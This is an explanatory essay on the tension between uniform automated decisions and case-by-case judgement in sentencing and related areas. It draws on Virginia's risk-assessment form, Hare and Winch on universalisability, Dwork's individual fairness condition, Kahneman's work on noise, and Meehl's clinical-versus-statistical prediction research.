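# Consistency and Contextual Judgement in Automated Moral Decisions

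## The conflict between uniform decisions and judging each case

Automated decision systems use recorded facts about a person or case to make or recommend a decision. Some are computer programs that learn from past data, and others are forms with points to add up. Criminal courts use them to estimate who will reoffend, transplant services use them to rank patients, and examination boards use them to set grades. Much of their appeal is their uniformity, since the same facts give the same answer whoever is on duty. Many are also said to optimise, which means choosing the option or policy that scores highest on a stated objective, usually an average over many cases.

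Moral and legal traditions also value contextual judgement, which means deciding by the features of the particular case, including features that no rule or model listed in advance. This usually requires discretion, the authority to choose among outcomes that the rules leave open or to depart from a rule. *A matter of justice* (Bonicalzi, 2022) describes a trade-off between consistency and contextual judgement. Automation could remove the bad variability of human judges, who tire and have prejudices, but it could also remove their good flexibility, including the ability to bend a rule when circumstances require it. It is hard to remove one and keep the other, because bias often enters in the same cases that call for discretion.

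### Two thieves with the same score

Joan and Ruth are hypothetical 29-year-olds who each stole a $1,500 bicycle in Virginia, which is enough for a felony larceny conviction. Each has one previous felony conviction and has been jailed once before. A risk score is a statistical estimate, based on recorded features, of how likely a person is to do something such as reoffend. Joan and Ruth have the same recorded features, so their scores are identical. Joan stole the bicycle to sell it and regrets only the arrest. Ruth stole hers shortly after losing her home, has repented, and cares for her disabled father, who depends on her.

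A uniform system that works from the score alone gives both women the same result, but a judge might not. If the thefts had happened in England, the judge would have started from the Sentencing Council's guideline *Theft from the person*, which also covers stolen bicycles. For a theft of this value that involved some planning, the starting point is a high-level community order, and the range runs from a low-level community order to 36 weeks in custody. Within that range, the judge may give weight to genuine remorse, care of dependent relatives, and a difficult background or circumstances, including poverty and insecure housing. The list is expressly not exhaustive. The court must follow the guideline unless doing so would be "contrary to the interests of justice". So two thefts of the same bicycle might put Joan near the top of the range and Ruth near the bottom.

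Appeal courts also set a starting point and then consider the individual case. In *Rex v Sita Tamang* (2025), an English court found a three-year sentence too high and put the starting point for all the offending at around 27 months. It then considered the offender's genuine remorse, immediate admissions and previous good character, and the 21-month delay before sentencing.

Virginia's judges have similar discretion. They may sentence above or below the range the state's guidelines recommend, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines Data*. Since July 2021, a judge who finds that a defendant has accepted responsibility or expressed remorse can also lower the bottom of the range, to zero if it was three years or less. The commission's *VCSC Newsletter Fall 2021* (2021) lists finding housing and supporting family members among the reasons judges had previously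 given for such leniency. Ruth isn't guaranteed leniency, though, because another judge could hear the same facts and send her to prison.

### How a record becomes a decision

Virginia also uses a points form to identify people convicted of drug and property offences who could safely receive a sentence other than prison or jail. The form applies only when the ordinary guidelines recommend incarceration and the person has no violent felony on record. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2012 Annual Report* (2012) sets out the form for larceny and fraud, which is simple enough to complete by hand.

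Somebody has to record a person's features before a tool can use them. *Sentencing algorithms and equal consideration of interests* (Bracanović, 2025) divides the features that such tools use into static ones, such as age and prior arrests, and dynamic ones, such as employment, drug use and attitudes to crime. Virginia's form has five entries: age at the time of the offence, sex combined with the type of offence, earlier felony convictions, earlier incarcerations, and whether the person was under legal restraint at the time. An earlier version also had entries for employment and marital status, which the Commission dropped partly because the people filling in the form often could not find the information.

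Remorse is even harder to record as an entry. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission notes that 97% of defendants in US federal courts receive some reduction for accepting responsibility, nearly always because they pleaded guilty. Almost everyone qualifies, so the reduction does not distinguish Ruth from Joan.

The next step is to choose a model or rule that links the features to an outcome. For larceny and fraud, the Commission studied 996 people over the three years after their release and counted a person as reoffending if an arrest in that time led to a felony conviction. It then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each feature a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The form expresses the weights as whole points, which add up to the score.

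| Recorded feature | Joan | Ruth | Ruth, if she had been 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at the offence | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Woman convicted of larceny | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| One earlier felony conviction | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One earlier incarceration | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Not under legal restraint | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 38 | 38 | 29 |
| Alternative to incarceration? | Not recommended | Not recommended | Recommended |

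The form recommends an alternative punishment only for offenders who score 31 points or fewer. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission set this threshold by vote, not by regression. The state legislature had originally asked for a form that would divert the 25% of eligible offenders with the lowest risk. In 2012 the commission considered many possible thresholds and chose those that kept the share of people recommended for an alternative close to its existing level, which for larceny and fraud meant 41.6% instead of 42.6%. A lower threshold would have sent more people to prison on the same evidence.

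The last step is the outcome, which depends on which side of the threshold a case falls. In some systems the output is the decision, but in Virginia it is advice that judges often decline. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) records 4,225 eligible cases in the fiscal year 2025. The form recommended an alternative in 49% of them, and judges gave one in just under half of those.

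### What "statistically optimal" means

A decision system is statistically optimal when no other policy available to it does better, on average, by a stated objective. The objective assigns a loss *L*(*π*(*x*), *y*) to each combination of decision and conduct, where *x* is a person's record, *π*(*x*) is the decision that policy *π* gives for that record, and *y* is what the person would do if released. The optimal policy has the smallest average loss over everyone to whom it applies. Optimality therefore describes the policy's average performance, not its decision about any particular person.

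Suppose that 100 people share a score of 38, that 40 of them would reoffend if released, and that nothing on the record shows which 40. Suppose also that the objective assigns a penalty of 1 for each person imprisoned who would not have reoffended and 2 for each person released who does. Releasing everyone gives a total penalty of 80, imprisoning everyone gives 60, and choosing some of them by lot gives a total in between, on average. Imprisoning everyone is therefore the optimal policy, even though it is an error under the same objective for 60 of the 100. If the two errors instead carry a penalty of 1 each, releasing everyone gives 40 and imprisoning everyone still gives 60, so release becomes optimal, although no fact about any of the 100 people has changed.

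Virginia's 2012 larceny and fraud model correctly identified 79.3% of the people who did not reoffend, against 76.3% for the form then in use. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission projected that 18.8% of those the new form recommended for an alternative to prison would reoffend, down from 21.8%, with almost the same share of people kept out of prison. These overall rates are better, but the model still misclassified about a fifth of the people who did not reoffend. The Commission acknowledges this limit in its description of a separate form for sex offenders, which says that risk assessment builds profiles from "overall group outcomes" and that no model predicts with perfect accuracy.

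Critics object that this fails to judge the individual at all. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts the authority that an algorithm draws from populations with the law's older reliance on careful evaluation of the person. Bracanović, who ultimately defends sentencing algorithms, first presents the objection through the lawyers of an imaginary prisoner. They compare his treatment to that of a would-be military pilot whose weight the military estimates from people of similar build instead of weighing him. The comparison slightly favours their side, because the military could weigh the pilot but no one can measure a person's conduct next year. A judge who studies Ruth closely and predicts that she will stay out of trouble is also relying on experience of other people. But the judge has more to go on than five entries, and can ask questions that are not forecasts, such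 as how much Ruth is to blame and what would happen to her father.

### Repeating, treating alike and being right

People who call a decision system reliable or fair may mean any of three things, and the case of the two thieves shows how much these differ.

Repeatability means giving the same output whenever the same input recurs, whether or not that output is right. The form is repeatable, so Ruth's five entries will add up to 38 today or next month, in any courthouse in the state. This removes a good deal of noise, the unwanted variation in judgements of the same case. But the same person may not always get the same score, because the score depends on what somebody managed to write down. Under the older form, information on employment or marital status was missing, or the preparer had flagged a gap, in 14.2% of eligible cases in fiscal year 2011. Preparers had instructions to add no points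 for a fact they did not know, so two people with the same history could receive different recommendations because one file was less complete.

Consistency also requires treating cases alike unless a morally relevant feature distinguishes them. If Ruth's lost home, her repentance and her father's dependence on her are morally relevant, then the form treats her case and Joan's alike when they are different. It also treats similar cases differently, as the last column of the table shows. If Ruth had turned 30 just before the theft, with the same record and remorse, she would have scored 29 and received the recommendation she was denied. Age does carry statistical information, since around 29% of people aged 21 to 29 in the Commission's sample reoffended, against slightly more than 25% of those aged 30 to 43. Any system of age bands also needs a cutoff somewhere, but it would be hard to justify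 to Ruth a prison sentence that depended on her birthday.

Correctness is another separate property, which a decision has when its outcome is right given everything relevant to it. Suppose prison would be right for Joan and wrong for Ruth. Then the form gives Ruth the wrong result even if its arithmetic and its estimate of her risk are exactly right. Because the form is repeatable, it will also give the wrong result to the next person in her position. A judge who tossed a coin would be inconsistent but might reach the right result for Ruth.

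The claim that the form fails Ruth rests on the moral premise that something besides risk should count. Someone who thinks risk alone should decide who goes to prison will say that Joan and Ruth really are alike and that the form is right to ignore everything else. Existing law does not take that view. Youth, for example, can raise an offender's assessed risk and also be a reason for a lighter sentence. An offender under 21 gets 22 points on the Virginia form, more than two-thirds of the way to the threshold, because young people reoffend more. Under the Sentencing Council's guideline, immaturity in an offender aged 18 to 25 may be a reason to reduce the sentence, since it can lessen responsibility and make custody harder to bear.

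### Three reasons for leniency

Even people who agree that Ruth should receive less than Joan may have different reasons for it.

Equity corrects a general rule where applying it would be unjust in a particular case. It would help Ruth on the ground that a form made for ordinary thefts overstates what a woman who had just lost her home deserves. Mercy means imposing less than a person deserves or justice permits, out of concern for that person. A merciful judge could accept that Ruth has earned a prison term and still spare her the distress of leaving her father without care. Forgiveness means that a wronged person gives up resentment or a claim against the wrongdoer. Here it is up to the owner of the bicycle, who might be moved by Ruth's repentance whatever the court decides.

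## What treating like cases alike requires

A defender of Virginia's form and a judge who spares Ruth can both appeal to the principle that courts should treat like cases alike. They disagree about whether Ruth's case is like Joan's. Philosophers call the principle formal justice because it settles the form of a just decision but leaves the content open.

Writers usually credit the principle of treating like cases alike to Aristotle, who remarks in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that quarrels begin when equals receive unequal shares or unequals receive equal ones. Peters (1996) considers this credit misleading in *Foolish Consistency*. For Aristotle, justice gives each person a share in proportion to merit. Two people of equal merit will then have equal shares, but each has that share because of merit, and comparing the two adds no further reason for it.

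The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw that the precept to treat like cases alike is incomplete. *Concept, Principle, and Norm*, a paper on equality before the law, quotes his view that justice combines this constant precept with a "shifting or varying criterion" for deciding when cases are alike. The paper gives the example of a court that sentences everyone with a property P to a prison term 25% longer than everyone else's. If P is premeditation, and premeditation merits a term that much longer, the court is rightly treating different cases differently. The same increase is a clear case of unequal treatment if P is having certain parents. Giving everyone the same sentence would not avoid the problem, because it would ignore premeditation as well as parentage.

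### Westen's objection that equality is empty

The legal scholar Peter Westen (1982), in *The Empty Idea of Equality*, drew from the same gap the harsher conclusion that the principle has no content and people should stop using it. Burton (1982), in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"*, sets out the reasoning before attacking it. If "alike" meant alike in every respect, the principle would apply to nobody, and if it meant alike in any respect, the principle would require the same treatment for everyone. "Alike" must therefore mean alike in some morally relevant respect. But nobody can tell who is alike in that sense without first adopting a rule about who should receive what, and that rule already determines how to treat each person.

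Peters illustrates the circularity with a statute that lets people practise law if and only if they pass the bar examination. Two applicants are in the same situation if both passed or both failed, regardless of height or birthday, because the statute makes passing the test of entitlement. So "people in the same situation are entitled to the same treatment" reduces to "people with the same entitlement have the same entitlement", which is true but useless.

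Chemerinsky (1983), in *In Defense of Equality*, replied that Westen had proved only the obvious point that equality is insufficient by itself. He argued that it is still the only concept that tells us that different treatment matters. In one of his examples, a city board refuses laundry permits to every Chinese applicant and grants them to 79 of 80 white applicants, under an ordinance that does not mention race. Peters thinks equality is still a tautology, and complains that Westen's critics offer examples when they should explain how a tautology could create a duty. Westen can explain what is wrong in the laundry case with a rule that race is no ground for refusing a permit, but the rule cannot reveal that the board is breaking it. Any one refusal might look ordinary, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares the applicants, so comparison is at least good evidence of a hidden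 reason.

Burton replies that rules also need help from outside. Suppose one state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, and another makes it a crime to hang any person, including the governor. The US Constitution protects "the freedom of speech", but its words don't make clear whether burning or hanging a dummy is speech. A court has to judge whether the act is more like a public speech against the governor or more like hanging one's spouse, which means deciding which cases are alike. Burton concludes that the test of emptiness is too broad, because if equality is empty for needing outside help, so are the rules that Westen wanted to put in its place. Even a points form needs such help, since somebody has to decide what counts as an earlier incarceration.

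The principle can also be read in a way that is not circular. D'Amato (1983), in *Is Equality a Totally Empty Idea?*, observed that a single counterexample would defeat a thesis as absolute as Westen's, and *Concept, Principle, and Norm* describes a kind of case that would serve. In a case of this kind, a court has wrongly imprisoned 99 people in Ruth's position and now has to sentence Ruth. The correct rule favours sparing her, but a principle of following past treatment of like cases would favour prison. Because the two favour different outcomes, the principle cannot merely restate the rule. This does not settle whether anyone should accept the principle.

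Westen is right on the point most relevant to decision systems. Anyone who argues that a system treats people fairly because it treats like cases alike must also defend the features it uses to sort cases.

### Hare's argument from universalisability

R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, argued in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) that the commitment to judge like cases alike comes from the meaning of moral words. According to his thesis of universalisability, a moral judgement about one case commits the judge to the same judgement about every relevantly similar case. A judge who thinks that the court ought to spare Ruth is therefore committed to thinking that it ought to spare anyone whose case is relevantly similar to hers.

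1. The judgement needs a reason, and the reason must be some feature of the case. Two cases cannot differ only in that one ought to end in prison and the other ought not.
2. The feature must be one that other people could share. "She lost her home shortly before the theft" qualifies. "She is Ruth" does not, because it names a person without describing her.
3. A feature that justifies leniency for Ruth justifies it for anyone else who has it, unless the other case has some further feature that makes a difference.
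4. The judge must therefore be lenient in the next such case, or point to a relevant difference, or take back the judgement about Ruth.

Hare held that a person who refuses all of these options has made a logical mistake about the word "ought", not yet a moral one. The third premise is the most open to attack, particularly from holists about reasons, who think a feature can favour an act in one case and count against it in another. The "unless" clause already allows for much of their view.

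Hare applied the argument to imaginary cases as well as real ones. In his example, B could have A jailed for an unpaid debt, but B owes money to C on the same terms. If B concludes "I ought to have A jailed", B must accept that C ought to have B jailed, which few debtors will do. The argument still applies if C does not exist, because B must say what ought to happen if C did. But it has force only against people who care what happens to them. Hare admitted that a fanatic who would willingly go to prison for the sake of the principle passes the test, so a person can be consistent and still be wrong.

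The four steps don't limit how long the description can be. Hare distinguished universal principles, which name no individuals, from general ones, which give little detail. "Courts should spare thieves who stole just after losing their homes, have repented and care for a disabled parent" is much less general than "Courts should spare thieves", but it is just as universal. A judge who responds to fifty details of Ruth's life is as consistent as one who uses a form with five entries, so long as the judge would respond in the same way to those details in someone else's life.

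Even with this freedom, arbitrary distinctions fail because nobody will stand by them in the other cases they cover. A judge might spare anyone who steals a blue bicycle on a Tuesday, a description that also names nobody, but would then have to maintain sincerely that an otherwise identical theft on a Wednesday deserves prison. A distinction based on Ruth's duties to her father might well hold up. A change in a case's wording, which researchers use to test language models for consistency, is even more clearly not a reason for a new verdict.

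The universalisability test is weaker in practice than in theory, because no two real cases match in every detail and a determined judge can always find a difference. Peters remarks on the "amazing ingenuity" with which lawyers and judges distinguish earlier decisions they would rather not follow. The test constrains a judge who says which features mattered and answers honestly about the next case, but it does little to constrain one who gives no reasons.

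### Captain Vere and Billy Budd

Peter Winch, a British philosopher, rejected the thesis itself in *The Universalizability of Moral Judgements* (1965). His example is Herman Melville's story *Billy Budd*, set on a British warship in 1797, soon after serious mutinies in the fleet. A petty officer named Claggart falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor, of plotting mutiny. Billy, whose stammer keeps him from replying, strikes Claggart, who dies. The captain, Vere, believes that Billy is innocent before God but that naval law in wartime requires the death penalty, and he persuades the officers of a hastily assembled court to impose it.

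Winch asked what he would have done as captain. After going through the considerations that Vere had weighed, he concluded that he would have found it morally impossible to condemn a man who was innocent in that sense. Yet he did not conclude that Vere had acted wrongly. In Winch's view, part of deciding what one ought to do in such a situation is finding out something about oneself, and another serious person may find out something different. So two people can reach opposite verdicts about what they must do in the same case, and both be right. Winch did not mean that any answer will do, and his argument would not support a captain who hanged Billy to save himself trouble.

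One response is that somebody must have made a mistake. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, which defends Winch and holds that no one has refuted him, attributes this response to many present-day moral realists, who would suspect that Vere or Winch had misperceived the situation. Another response is that both courses were permissible, in which case "either captain may do either thing" is a universal judgement and Hare's thesis stands. But this changes the example, because neither Vere nor Winch thought he had a choice. A defender of Hare could also say that the cases differ because the captains have different characters. This preserves the thesis but leaves it with little force, because any two people differ in character, so any two deciders could disagree about anything and claim to be judging different cases.

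Leo Zaibert's *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021) assesses how far the principle survives recent challenges. Zaibert stresses that these challenges cast doubt only on the claim that what is good or bad for one agent in a situation must be so for any other agent similarly placed, not on morality at large. Zaibert concludes that the principle survives "in a sense", but calls the result neither an unqualified victory nor an inspiring one. The reply about character suggests why a defender might be disappointed, because a principle that can accommodate any difference between two people no longer offers them much guidance.

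Even if Winch is right, his argument supports disagreement between judges less than it may seem to. He writes about what a person can bring himself to do, but what matters to Billy is whether he hangs. On Winch's account, that depends on which captain Billy sails under, for reasons that have nothing to do with Billy. A defendant can reasonably object to this even if neither judge has made a mistake. The argument also doesn't justify disagreement between two sentencing programs about the same file, unless there is something that is morally impossible for each program to do.

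### Individual fairness as a formula

Computer scientists have turned the principle into a condition that a program can satisfy or violate. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that for every two people *x* and *y*,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

*M* is the decision procedure. It assigns each person a chance of each possible outcome, so *M*(*x*) might be a 0.9 chance of release and a 0.1 chance of detention. *D* measures how far apart two people's chances are, and *d* measures how different the people are for the purpose of this decision, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for the greatest. The condition, usually called individual fairness, is that the gap between two people's chances may not exceed the relevant difference between the people.

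A simple choice for *D* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all the outcomes. Suppose that a court's program gives Ruth a 0.9 chance of release and Joan a 0.4 chance. Their chances of detention are then 0.1 and 0.6, and

*D* = ½ (|0.9 − 0.4| + |0.1 − 0.6|) = 0.5.

Suppose *d* is based almost entirely on criminal history and puts the two women 0.1 apart. Since 0.5 is greater than 0.1, the program violates the condition and is unfair to Joan. If *d* also counts caring duties and puts the women 0.6 apart, the program satisfies the condition, even though neither woman's chances have changed. The moral question is therefore how to set *d*, which expresses Hart's varying criterion as a number.

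Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to such a metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and they expect a real one to be only society's best current approximation to the truth. They do not want the organisation that makes the decisions to choose it. A regulator might impose it, or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and it should be public and open to revision. Publication is an advantage over a judge's unspoken sense of who resembles whom. But every pair of people needs a distance that somebody could defend, and the 996 people in Virginia's larceny and fraud study form 495,510 pairs.

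The condition also differs from the everyday principle in that it limits how differently a program may treat two people but never requires it to treat them differently. Dwork and colleagues note that a procedure that gives everyone the same chances always satisfies it. A program that gave Ruth and Joan each a 0.4 chance of release would therefore pass, even with a distance of 0.6 between them. Hart thought that "treat like cases alike" needed the addition "and treat different cases differently", and Ruth's complaint depends entirely on that addition.

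Because the condition applies to chances, it does not guarantee equal outcomes either. Two people with no relevant difference between them could each have a 0.5 chance of release, and one could go home while the other stayed in jail. Fixed thresholds are hard to reconcile with the condition. On Virginia's form, the birthday that would change Ruth's recommendation moves her chance of getting the new recommendation from 0 to 1, so *D* equals 1. The form could satisfy the condition only if one birthday counted under *d* as the greatest possible difference between two offenders. Otherwise the chances would have to rise gradually with age, which would mean deciding cases near the threshold by lottery, and Ruth might find that no easier to accept than a decision based on her birthday.

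Dwork and colleagues have the program minimise its average loss subject to this condition, which standard methods can do efficiently. Suppose the loss would be lowest if the program released Ruth with certainty and detained Joan with certainty. If the two women were 0.1 apart, their chances of release could differ by at most 0.1.

Researchers often contrast individual fairness with group fairness, which compares results across groups such as men and women. One version of group fairness, statistical parity, requires that the people who receive each outcome have the same demographic make-up as the whole population. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) describes an employer who adjusts a hiring model because it favours men. A man then fails to get an interview, although women with very similar qualifications get one. The adjustment seems to have increased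 group fairness but reduced individual fairness.

Binns argues that the two do not conflict in principle. The man counts as similar to the women only if one leaves sex out of the comparison and takes qualifications at face value, and consistency alone cannot justify either step. Suppose a college believes that discrimination lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It could act on that belief by equalising admission rates, or by defining *d* so that a score of 1500 from that group counts as similar to 1600 from the other. If the college instead thought that free choices explained the gap, it would have no such reason to do either. On this account, the real dispute is about what causes the gap and what applicants are responsible for. Binns is persuasive about the principles, but a college that cannot settle those questions will still have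 to choose a measure.

Binns also warns that the name "individual fairness" can be misleading. Individual fairness gives the same prediction to everyone who shares the chosen features, so it still generalises about groups, though very small ones. It does not give Ruth the contextual judgement that he calls individual justice.

### Consistency when the uniform treatment is wrong

The court in the earlier example has wrongly imprisoned 99 people in Ruth's position. Peters, in an article on following precedent, says their treatment gives the court no reason to imprison her. In Peters's view, consistency between decisions is valuable only for its consequences, and no court should do an injustice for the sake of consistency.

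*Concept, Principle, and Norm* reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment. A court treats every case unjustly but with complete regularity. Then, through a series of mistakes, it handles a single case justly. Nobody notices, and nobody ends up better or worse off. If like treatment mattered in itself, there would be something to regret, because the court would have had some reason, however weak, to commit its usual injustice. The paper finds no such reason. A reviewer of the paper had the opposite intuition, and the argument gives anyone who shares that intuition little reason to abandon it.

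The legal philosopher Alfonso Ruiz Miguel offers an example on the other side. By law an office must issue certificates a day after the application, but it usually issues them in five minutes. After an argument with one applicant, an official tells him to come back the next day. The official has followed the rule, yet the man seems to have suffered an injustice. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* attributes this reaction to the official's malice, the public humiliation and the fact that the man is worse off than everyone else. This is plausible, because few people would object much if the official had quietly begun to follow the rule with that applicant and continued with all the later ones.

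The demand for consistency is harder to dismiss when the law permits several sentences and a court gives one offender ten weeks and an exactly similar offender fourteen. Neither sentence is wrong alone, but the second offender will want to know the reason for the extra four weeks. The objection that mercy to one offender is unfair to others rests on the same demand for a reason. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* doubts that the earlier case binds the court even here, because the two cases could have come up in the opposite order. That explains why ten weeks has no special claim to be the standard, but it still gives the second offender no reason why there should be two standards.

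Where consistency has no value in itself, it may still be a useful habit. *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* points out that courts in a system of precedent treat different cases as if they were alike, in order to serve other goals. *Concept, Principle, and Norm* describes some of the benefits of following earlier decisions. Courts don't have to work everything out again. Their decisions may be more accurate, because many competent judges who agree are more likely to be right than one judge alone. Judges can also check their own biases by comparing their conclusions with decisions they did not make.

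Only the first of these benefits carries over easily to a program. Agreement among judges is good evidence when they have thought about the question separately, but a program's decisions in a thousand similar cases amount to one opinion, because they all come from the same procedure. For the same reason, comparing a decision with the program's earlier outputs cannot reveal its bias. A uniform mistake is at least easy to trace. Anyone who finds that the form gave the wrong result for Ruth can search the records for everyone with the same five entries, then check which of them had also lost a home or had someone to care for.

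## The case for uniform rules: noise and statistical prediction

People can doubt that consistency has value in itself and still want courts and agencies to follow uniform rules. Their best evidence is that officials who hear similar cases in the same building reach very different results, and that simple formulas usually predict what people will do at least as well as experts do.

### Asylum and the choice of judge

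*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, covered 140,000 decisions by 225 US immigration judges over four and a half years, as well as decisions by other officials. In the federal immigration court in Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Half of the judges there had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. In one regional asylum office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from 0% to 68%. *Noise* (2021), a book about variation in professional judgement by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, cites the 5% and 88% figures when it compares the US asylum system to a lottery, but suggests that they apply more broadly than to Colombian applicants before two Miami judges.

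Differences between the applicants cannot easily explain the Miami gap, because the applicants had the same nationality and a clerk assigned the cases at random. If both judges had heard the same 100 claims, the lenient judge would have granted at least 83 that the strict judge refused. If each claim has one right answer, one of the judges would have been wrong in each of those 83 cases, so careful attention to the individual case cannot justify both judges' decisions.

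Ramji-Nogales and colleagues also found that applicants' chances varied with the judge's gender and previous work experience. They asked for better training and a stronger, more independent system of appeals, rather than quotas. *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned* (2017), by TRAC, a research centre that analyses US government records, reported the same problem ten years later.

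### Bias, noise and error

Kahneman and colleagues separate two sources of error. Bias is the average error in a set of judgements, and noise is their unwanted scatter, which they measure by the standard deviation. If several people estimate the same quantity, each person's error is the shared bias *b* plus a personal deviation *e*, and the deviations average zero. The square of each error is *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Averaged over everyone, the middle term vanishes, which leaves

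mean squared error = bias² + noise².

Bias and noise therefore count equally. In one of the book's examples, a company's sales forecasts are 10% too high on average and have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The mean squared error is 100 + 100 = 200, and halving either the bias or the noise reduces it to 100 + 25 = 125. Halving the noise makes very large errors rarer and leaves the average error no worse, although it raises the share of forecasts that are too high from 84% to 98%.

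An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer by giving the same cases to several people, which the book calls a noise audit. In an audit of sentencing published in 1981, 208 federal judges each sentenced the same 16 hypothetical offenders, who had committed robbery or fraud. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and in the average case the judges' sentences had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Two judges picked at random would have differed by about 3.8 years over the same offender.

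Kahneman and colleagues call this total variation system noise, and they divide it according to where it comes from. Level noise is variability in the average severity of different judges. Pattern noise is variability in how judges respond to particular cases, once their average severity is taken out. One judge may be harsh in general but gentle with white-collar offenders, for example. The two combine in the same way as bias and noise:

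system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

Occasion noise is variability in one judge's decisions about the same case at different times, because of tiredness, mood or the cases that came before. If an audit shows each judge each case only once, its figure for pattern noise includes occasion noise. In the 1981 audit, total noise was 3.4 years and level noise was 2.4 years. Pattern noise was therefore also about 2.4 years, since 3.4² − 2.4² is about 5.8, the square of 2.4.

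Some of the level noise had recognisable causes. Judges who saw rehabilitation as the main purpose of a sentence gave shorter prison terms than those who stressed deterrence or keeping offenders off the streets, and judges in the South gave longer terms than judges elsewhere. Pattern noise is harder to detect in ordinary court records. Only one immigration judge initially decides each asylum claim, so if two judges each grant half their claims, their grant rates don't show whether they would disagree about nearly every applicant.

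### Two judges and two cases

A small example shows how the arithmetic works and what it leaves out. Judges A and B each sentence the same two offenders.

| Sentence in years | First case | Second case | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Judge B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average for the case | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Both judges average four years, so level noise is zero. Judge A's sentence is one year below the average in the first case and one year above it in the second, and Judge B's sentences are the reverse. Each of the four deviations squares to 1, so the pattern variance is 1, and the square of system noise is also 1.

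Suppose that the first offender, like Ruth, had strong mitigation, which A saw and B missed, and that the right sentences were two years and six. Then A was right both times. If instead A simply liked the first offender and disliked the second, and both deserved four years, B was right both times. The pattern variance is 1 in both cases, so we cannot tell from it which judge was right. Kahneman and colleagues treat the average sentence as the just one for the calculation, though they acknowledge that what they call an error "may in fact correct an injustice".

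A court can still use the statistic to find a minimum for the mean squared error, which is never smaller than noise² because bias² cannot be negative. Whatever the right sentences are, these two judges have a mean squared error of at least 1. If A is right, their error is 2. In that case, a rule imposing the average sentences of three and five years would cut the error to 1, while a rule imposing B's sentences would raise it to 4, although both rules would remove all the noise. Removing noise by averaging always reduces error by this measure, but fixing on one answer may increase it.

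This calculation assumes that a correct sentence exists and that errors in both directions are equally bad. Kahneman and colleagues restrict the error equation to predictions, such as forecasts and estimates, which have a true value to aim at. They say it does not apply to evaluative judgements, where a true value is much harder to identify and errors in opposite directions are rarely equally bad. A sentence is at least partly evaluative, and a year too long in prison may be much worse than a year too short. The equation therefore supports uniform rules most clearly in prediction, while the argument against noisy sentencing depends more on the unfairness of leaving punishment to chance.

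### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists began comparing experts with formulas long before anyone talked of noise audits. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinical or statistical prediction was more accurate when both used the same information about a person. He used "clinical prediction" to mean an expert's informal judgement and "statistical prediction" to mean a fixed procedure based on how often things had happened in the past. He limited the comparison to questions with a few possible answers, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole.

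*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors for men seeking parole in Illinois, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with 16 or more favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

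Burgess also compared his form with two prison psychiatrists. Of the men each psychiatrist expected to succeed on parole, 85% and 80% did, compared with about 86% for the form. Of the men each expected to violate parole, about 30% and 51% did, compared with about 51% for the form. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the form made a prediction for every man. The form matched or beat both psychiatrists, though sometimes only narrowly, and about half of the men it marked as likely violators did not violate parole.

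Many people at the time rejected the whole approach. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life will determine whether he does. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to a similar complaint in medicine that if every patient were unique in the relevant sense, a doctor could not learn from earlier patients either. Hill's reply is a good answer to experts who claim that experience helps them predict, but not to a judge asking what somebody deserves.

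Later research strongly supported Meehl. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods, which include statistical ones, were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In Recht's breakdown of the 136 comparisons, the mechanical method was ahead by roughly five percentage points or more in 46%, about level with the clinician in 48%, and clearly behind in under 6%. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), found that 52% of 48 comparisons favoured the statistical method, 10% favoured the clinician, and the rest were about even.

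Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the information included a clinical interview. This is awkward for defenders of contextual judgement, because one would expect an expert to notice things in an interview that a form leaves out.

Recht argues that the statistical method wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average success. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 people with the same record would reoffend. A rule designed for accuracy alone predicts that none of them will, and is right in 60 cases. An expert who rightly expects 40 to reoffend, but cannot tell which, might pick 40 at random. On average, this expert would be right in only 52 cases, 16 reoffenders and 36 others. The expert can beat the rule only by knowing something relevant that the record omits, such as a newly broken leg that will keep a regular filmgoer at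 home. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such things. But he wrote that once the expert has made a definite prediction, "we can check up on him actuarially", by counting how often such predictions come true.

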